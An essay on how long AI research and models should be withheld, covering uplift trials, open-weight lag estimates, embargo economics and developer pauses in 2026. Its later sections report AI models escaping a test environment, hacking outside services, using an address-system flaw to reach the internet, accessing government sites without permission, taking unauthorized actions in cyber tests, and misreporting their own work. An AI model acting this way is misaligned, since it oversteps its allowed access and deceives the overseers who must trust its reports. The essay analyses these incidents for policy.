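Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%.

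These answers allow a rough estimate of expected harm. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths a year, or about 33 a month. But a quarter of respondents put the original risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The additional deaths would also come from widespread access to powerful models, and nobody has estimated what share a single paper would contribute.

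### How developers judge their own models

Companies have to decide on each new model before a long trial could finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety document issued with the model on 1 September, defines two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

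In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It later reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, and on Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September.

Experts developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it produced few new ideas and made errors, some by a factor of ten or more, that non-experts tended to miss.

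MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, objects that the CB-2 verdict depends mostly on human exercises of this kind. Three chemists who disagree so widely are a weak basis for a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November model, Mythos 5.2, falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have met the threshold.

Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, up from 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether an estimate of 20 days would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed the CB-2 threshold in 2026, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

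The verdicts mainly affect who may use a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use the version with strong safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply to use the other version. This arrangement has no end date, so it is not a precedent for how long a publication embargo should last.

The same evaluations also produced some evidence about *c*, the harm done by withholding, because keeping a model from everyone would delay defenders too. In one exercise, biologists without specialist knowledge used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of plant specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

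### Records of misuse

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Gounder (2026), a physician, puts the number of cases at five in the commentary *Anthropic report*. The word "could" matters because a scientist developing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as one developing a weapon. Anthropic says beneficial and harmful uses are often hard to tell apart. These cases show that worrying use occurs, but not that anyone came close to making a weapon.

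They also involved trained scientists, whereas the trials by Hong and Gupta and their colleagues tested novices. A finding that novices gain little is almost no evidence about how much someone who already knows how to run a laboratory would gain.

Records of cyberattacks have similar gaps. In November 2025 the company reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding assistant to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The company noticed the hackers because they were using its own service, where it could examine their activity. If an attacker downloads an openly available model and runs it on a private computer, the developer has no such record.

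Even on its own service, a company detects only the misuse it looks for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in one part of Anthropic's protections. The filters could not have stopped or flagged a dangerous request in those chats, though the gap does not show that any contractor did harm. A company that hires more investigators will find more cases, so a rising count may reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

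Image and voice tools are harder still to monitor once anyone can download them. The victim of a faked voice may report the fraud but rarely knows which program produced the voice. Researchers could compare reported frauds before and after a tool appeared, but they would have to separate its effect from that of rival tools and from changes in how often victims recognise and report fakes. Deceptions that nobody notices would be missing from both counts.

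All these records concern people using a tool, not people applying a method they read about in a paper.

### Access, publication and delay

An uplift trial compares people who can use an AI model with people who can't. To measure what a paper adds, researchers would have to give it to only half the volunteers. To measure how much harm a six-month embargo prevents, they would need to know what attackers and defenders do during those months, which no laboratory trial can reproduce.

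Suppose a trial shows that the bicycle-lock instructions raise a thief's chance of success from 5% to 25%, and suppose 100 thieves a month would read and try them. Publication then causes 20 extra thefts a month, and a six-month delay prevents 120. But if the lock-maker replaces every lock after one month, the delay prevents only 20. If the locks aren't replaced but 90% of the thieves already know the trick, it prevents 12. The trial result is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from *D*, the time defenders need, and from what thieves have already discovered.

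Publication can reduce the uplift that a trial measures. If a paper explains a method clearly, volunteers with only the internet can read it too, so the model gives its users less of an advantage. A small gap between the groups may therefore mean either that the task is very hard or that the necessary information is already public. Withholding another copy of the information would be pointless only in the second case.

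None of the trials or records described here compares AI results published immediately with similar results published after a delay. Software researchers have made a related comparison by counting attacks before and after flaws became public. AI companies could run a similar test on minor weaknesses, such as prompts that make a chatbot ignore one of its rules. Working with the people who find these prompts, they could randomly choose which to publish immediately and which to publish after 60 days, then count attempts to use each one on their own services. This would measure how fast attackers pick up a published prompt and how often they discover one independently. It would reveal little about rare disasters, because nobody could responsibly include the most dangerous results.

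### Who has to prove what

People draw opposite conclusions from such thin evidence. Some argue that publication should not be delayed without proof of harm. Withholding research definitely hinders researchers and defenders, while the best laboratory trial found no significant uplift. Companies can also profit from secrecy, and they could justify withholding anything if an imagined disaster were reason enough. On this view, whoever wants a delay must show that publication would probably do more harm than waiting.

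The other view is that nobody can wait for data on rare and severe harms. At the forecasters' median risk of 0.3% a year, a huge outbreak would happen about once in 333 years, and at 0.7% about once in 143. Records could not reveal such a change in time to be useful, because the first clear data point would be the disaster itself. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on attackers' inexperience. On this view, whoever wants to publish must show that the result is reasonably safe.

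Anthropic took the second approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, adding stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The protections were narrow and left most users unaffected, so they would have done little harm if they had proved unnecessary. Withholding a whole paper from everyone would do more harm if it proved unnecessary, so it needs a stronger reason.

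Both views go wrong if their supporters apply them without limit. Supporters of the first would treat a failure to detect harm as evidence of safety, although Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. Supporters of the second could justify permanent secrecy, because no experiment can prove that a result will never contribute to a catastrophe.

The burden of proof can instead shift over time. For a severe danger with a plausible route to harm, expert judgement may be enough to justify a short initial delay, since waiting a few weeks usually does little harm and publication cannot be undone. Anyone who wants to extend the delay should then have to show what the extra time will achieve, for instance by naming a defence in development and its expected completion date. They can supply that evidence without waiting for an attack. If they cannot name such a defence,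 they should have to justify indefinite secrecy openly instead of renewing a temporary delay.

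## How long an AI lead lasts and what delay is worth to a company

Extending a delay achieves little once others can do the same thing, so lead time, which is how long others take to match a developer's capability, limits what delay is worth to the public and the company. If any customer of a rival chatbot can get the bicycle-lock trick by asking for it, withholding the paper no longer protects cyclists or gives the company an advantage over its rival.

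Lead time limits how long a delay can be useful, as rediscovery does in the bicycle-lock model, but it does not justify waiting that long. If rivals will catch up in four months and the lock-maker needs six to replace the locks, secrecy may fail two months before the locks are safe.

### How evaluators date a lead

Measuring a lead requires a score and a release date for each model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with proprietary models. He counts back from the day an open-weight model became available to download to the day a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Kimi was still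 the best open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, borrows a method from educational testing. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has a capability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

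1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then finds the date when the leading American model had the same capability as the tested model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI tested in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

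On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Anyone who estimates a lead from public tests alone may therefore end a delay too early.

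Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by task length, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The leading closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open ones. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the open ones were about 4.4 months behind.

### Estimates for 2026

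Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the lag is the time between their release dates and GLM-5.2's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber capability, meaning skill at attacking software and networks. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the lag on its own index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of cyber capability.

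| Source | Models that lagged | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models | Task length | 4.4 months |
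| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 6 months |

A model can also match the leaders at one task and be far behind at another. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind at attacking software. The strongest models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. Cyber estimates are therefore a better guide than a general index for someone withholding a software exploit.

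It is unclear whether leads are shrinking. AISI's 2026 figure for the cyber lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released during most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general capabilities of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

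Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough comparison of American companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. The margin of error on each score is several points, so the three companies reached about the same level within eight weeks.

Dario Amodei gives a similar estimate in his announcement of Anthropic's training delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a race. If a lead lasts three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei knows more than outsiders about unreleased models, but he also has a reason to make his company's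 delay sound like a sacrifice.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before they released anything. The lead on a secret finding starts on the day of the discovery, so the time before release counts toward it. If a company discovers a dangerous method with a model it releases two months later, and open-weight models match that model four months after its release, outsiders catch up six months after the discovery.

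### Why a matching score is not a rediscovery

Even when another model matches the score, somebody still has to ask it the right question and pay for enough attempts. A second chatbot might do as well as the first on every test without any thief thinking to ask it about that brand of lock. If the chance that a thief uses it to find the trick is 5% a month once it is available, the secret will last another 20 months on average. If the chance is 50% a month, the secret will last two months on average. A four-month lead is compatible with either chance, because it indicates when the rediscovery rate *r* may rise but not how far. Copying a whole system, as two students did with GPT-2, is different because the copiers know exactly what they are trying to build.

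Rediscovery can also happen before other models catch up, because a weaker model may be good enough if its user has a hint. Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and they revealed where the flaws were. The model succeeded for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, even though it was 6 to 7 months behind the leaders in cyber capability.

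A team holding an unpublished result can test for rediscovery more directly. Each time a strong open-weight model appears, the team could privately ask it to reproduce the result without hints and record how many attempts it needs. If the model succeeds in a few attempts, the team should assume that people who would misuse the result can soon do the same. A failure is weaker evidence, because someone else might prompt the model better. The test would still be a better measure of how easily this particular result can be rediscovered than the model's average score on hundreds of unrelated tasks.

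### What waiting earns and costs

Google DeepMind's six-month embargo is the clearest example of an AI company delaying papers for commercial reasons. According to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or findings that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing today its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

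Six months might be a sensible commercial choice if rivals usually find the same innovations within that time, since the company would lose little by publishing afterward. The scientists' accounts explain why DeepMind wanted secrecy, but not why it chose six months or what it gained from the delay. Protecting a lead also cannot explain the reluctance to publish unflattering findings, because those may stay embarrassing after rivals catch up.

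An AI lead can lose its commercial value quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within a year. In one AISI comparison, on cyber tasks that both models could solve reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. A company facing such a competitor can charge its old price only for things the cheaper model does not do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations depended on the most advanced AI remaining scarce.

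These figures concern the value of being ahead, so they would help estimate what an embargo is worth to a company only if we also knew how much longer delaying a paper keeps the company ahead. If rivals would have found the innovation in a month anyway, a six-month embargo protects only one month of the lead.

Waiting can also cost a company money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he does not say how much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If growth continues at that rate, comes entirely from new models, and arrives six weeks late because of the training delay, a rough calculation puts revenue about 16% lower than without the delay, or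 roughly $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level of sales. If only a tenth of the growth comes from new models, the loss is nearer $0.3 billion. The true share is hard to estimate from sales figures alone, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Unlike a training delay, withholding a paper usually costs a company little income and may increase it, because the company can keep using the method in its products while its rivals learn nothing about it. Evidence that a training delay is expensive therefore doesn't show that withholding a paper would be.

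Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is a possible source for the cost of delay. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe risks, ranging from catastrophic misuse of AI to the possibility that customers will postpone purchases because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

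On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also indicated in the prospectus that it would not slow the development of advanced AI unilaterally, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved self-improving AI. These warnings about falling behind were a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, because about a month later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training on its own initiative.

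Companies selling shares have to describe risks to investors, which is one reason evidence about revenue can look more plentiful than evidence about harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about risks to everyone else.

Share prices are another possible measure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% amid rumours that it had an unpublished way to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, reported a price of $107, up 36% in five days, and acknowledged that many factors were involved. The shares had recently fallen into the $70s during a sell-off linked to the chip-maker Nvidia, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. News of the training delay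 was also circulating that day.

By that evening, Anthropic's announcement had proved less alarming than the rumour and concerned encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares were holding steady the next morning. If investors had bought shares because they believed Anthropic had a secret way to break RSA, some of them should have sold by then, although one morning's trading proves little. Even if the rumour did raise the price, investors may have valued Anthropic's apparent ability to make such a discovery, or the publicity, rather than the secrecy. To separate these influences, a researcher would need to study many announcements of withheld and published results and compare each price change with same-day changes in rivals' shares.

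For AI, evidence about revenue is mostly no stronger than evidence about harm. Companies can count their sales precisely, but the available figures measure the value of being ahead, not the value of delaying publication. DeepMind could measure the value of delay by comparing papers it embargoed with similar papers it published immediately, recording when rivals adopted each idea and how its own sales changed. Journal publishers also had exact accounts but never made the equivalent comparison. Studies of software flaws are more informative about delay because they counted attacks before and after publication. For the most dangerous AI results, evidence about both revenue and harm is poor.

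### Safety as a pretext

A company that profits from secrecy can call it caution, and outsiders who cannot see the result cannot easily check. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that this was an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but "could pay off in the long run". In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader asked whether the later training delay was "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pre-training some models and be moving on to the next stage anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle if so public a statement were only a cover for racing ahead. A third reader noted separately that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is costly.

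A danger can be real even if a company profits from delaying publication, and defenders need the same amount of time to fix it either way. But the terms of the delay can help outsiders judge the company's motive. A company concerned with safety should warn defenders promptly, withhold only the details that would help attackers, and publish those details when a fix is ready. It should also treat dangerous findings about its own models the same as findings about a rival's. A policy that withholds every commercially useful method, or every embarrassing comparison, has a purpose other than safety.

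One remedy is default expiry, under which the company must publish on a set date unless somebody outside it approves an extension. The company then has to keep justifying its secrecy if it wants a longer delay. Estimates of lead time could help set the first date. But if attackers could still use the result and no defence existed, automatic publication might do serious harm, so the outsiders would need real power to extend the delay.

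Those outsiders would have to see the result and have no financial stake in it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's. A company could ask such people to decide on each extension request and publish how many they refused. Formal independence may not be enough. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Each additional reviewer might also leak the secret, so a small panel is safer than a large one.

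Cryptography can provide some checks without revealing the result. The team can put its paper and a long random number through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short fingerprint, and publish only the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the paper. When the team later releases the paper and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed since the fingerprint appeared. Researchers could then establish that they were first without publishing early, so delay would harm them less. The fingerprint does not show what the paper is about, or whether it is correct or dangerous.

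A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing a sceptic that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a rough physical equivalent, the sceptic brings several locks of the brand, and the team takes each one behind a screen and returns it open. The sceptic learns that the team has a method, but not whether an ordinary thief could use it. Many claims about AI are too vague for a mathematical proof, so researchers may have to give a demonstration to trusted witnesses instead. Thieves may also start looking for the method once they know it exists.

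Neither technique shows why a company wants to wait, but a public register of fingerprints would make selective publication easier to notice. If a company registers a hundred papers and releases only the three that make it look good, outsiders can at least ask the reviewers about the other ninety-seven.

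## Delays that AI developers have chosen, from GPT-2 to 2026

AI companies usually explain why they are delaying something, but rarely why they chose a particular length of delay. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo covers papers, while most other delays have kept a trained model from the public or postponed training a new one.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any passage of text, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. It published a paper on the method but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million.

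OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It released the second version of GPT-2 in May, the third on 20 August and the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. It listed what it would consider before each release, including how soon others might copy the model and how easily people could use it to produce coherent text. It gave no rule for turning these considerations into a date, and the releases came roughly three months apart.

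The company used the time to gather evidence, which its staff and partners describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Staff who monitored public forums found discussions of misuse, which had declined by May, but no direct misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of articles written by the model out of 10. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91.

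OpenAI said that the small gap between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the largest version. This is a rare case of a measurement influencing when a delay ended, and a much higher final score might have prolonged it. But the scores do not explain why OpenAI released the model in November rather than September. The monitoring was also weak evidence of safety, because a competent propagandist would not discuss the work on a public forum.

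By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, or about one every five weeks. These groups were capable and mostly cautious, so that rate is weak evidence of how soon a spammer would have done the same. On 22 August the two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which had taken about $50,000 of computing.

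OpenAI withheld its original model for another 75 days. Anyone who wanted a model of that size could already download the students' copy, so those 75 days probably protected very little. The delay as a whole may still have given researchers time to study detection, but nobody could compare the outcome with that of an immediate release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It set no date for a general release, saying it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses of such models.

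Anthropic set a condition for releasing the model, but it set a time limit for publishing the flaws that the model had found. Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic published hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its unpublished reports. It promised to replace each hash with the full report within 135 days of warning the people responsible for the software. The limit combined a 90-day deadline with another 45 days for users to install the fix.

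The 135 days came from software security conventions, not from a study of what this AI model had changed. Landolt and colleagues calculated only later that the best head start in their model was 168 days, so that figure played no part in the original decision. Mosk checked some of the effects by studying companies with early access, but that study does not show how long the head start should have lasted.

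### The government's 30 days

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order does not require a licence. In practice the government has intervened more forcefully, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

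Thirty days is enough for some tests but not others. Government testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within a week, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took months. A government that wanted to base the period on evidence could record how long each test takes and how often a late test changes a decision. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials do this.

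### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled release

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the escape and Astra's possible capabilities as reasons for the company's new precautions.

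For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "the time necessary to meet those standards", but this does not explain why the work would take two weeks. Smaller training runs then resumed, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until the company had more evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people want. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that some larger runs waited longer than two weeks.

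A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. This time the company set a condition, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," as Beaumont quotes it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, and that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services. By then OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The 11 days are therefore roughly how long OpenAI took to install one defence to its own satisfaction, which gives one value of *D*, the time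 defenders need, though for a problem inside a single company.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra during this second pause. Beaumont, reporting for the Associated Press, called this a delay, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had cancelled an October launch and would work on the safety of later models instead. The model was more capable than its predecessor but did worse on two kinds of safety test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done for users, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

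This decision did follow a measurement, but OpenAI used the tests to decide whether to release the model, not how long the public would wait. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation, but nobody had announced 50 days as a target.

It is harder to know what the cancellation prevented. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed may not fix the underlying fault. OpenAI should therefore also evaluate the successor with tests it did not use in training. Barez also wanted independent oversight, because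 outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had reached its decision.

### Anthropic's measures of November

Anthropic had also paused some work over the summer after its models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. It stopped using the riskiest training environments for several weeks while it improved monitoring and isolation. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools.

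The measures in Amodei's essay of 30 November are easier to judge separately, because each delays a different activity and the length of each delay has a different basis.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and particularly wanted to make the model's weights (its trained parameters) harder to steal. No incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

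These transfers make it more plausible that the company intended to use the time. But Amodei does not base the six weeks on an estimate of how long the work would take. Since he may extend the delay in January, the six weeks are a minimum, followed by a review. Without a published standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company resumed because it had finished the work or because it felt pressure from rivals.

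Separately, Anthropic had held back the general release of some finished models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson applies the six-week figure to this delay, but the passage quoted in the same article says the classifiers must reach the standard Anthropic believes more capable models require, and gives no number of weeks. The company had also limited its employees' use of one new model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls.

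The third measure is a 14-day wait that Anthropic will try as an experiment after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the wait, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. In the bicycle-lock case, staff could not use a new chatbot to help build its successor, but this rule alone would not stop a customer from asking the chatbot about locks.

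Amodei also wants Congress to require such a wait from every leading developer. He suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let a government agency lengthen it substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The word "perhaps" and the width of the range suggest that he offered the figure as a starting point for negotiation and did not calculate it.

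A developer could base the wait on its own records of how many days after training its staff found each serious fault in each new model. If, for example, they found half the faults within 14 days and 90% within 60, the longer wait would have caught another 40%. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who already work inside Anthropic, could check the count. The records would still not include faults that nobody found, or show how much harm each recorded fault might have done.

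A fixed delay also holds back more progress as research speeds up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a 14-day wait in 2026 holds back about as much progress as a 28-day wait would have in 2025. Testing may not have sped up as much, so the same number of days could be less adequate for testing even though it holds back more progress.

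### Too short, or the wrong kind of delay?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI, has estimated how much Anthropic's waits would delay automation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

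The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect in this model, pushing back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can presumably begin with better methods. Amodei may be right that six weeks is a long time in a race between companies, and Lifland may also be right that the delay barely slows the technology.

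Lifland's figures are forecasts with wide uncertainty, but they are the most direct attempt to connect the length of these waits with an effect. Choosing a length from them would also require knowing how much extra time safety researchers need. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than even a 90-day wait would provide. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

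Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

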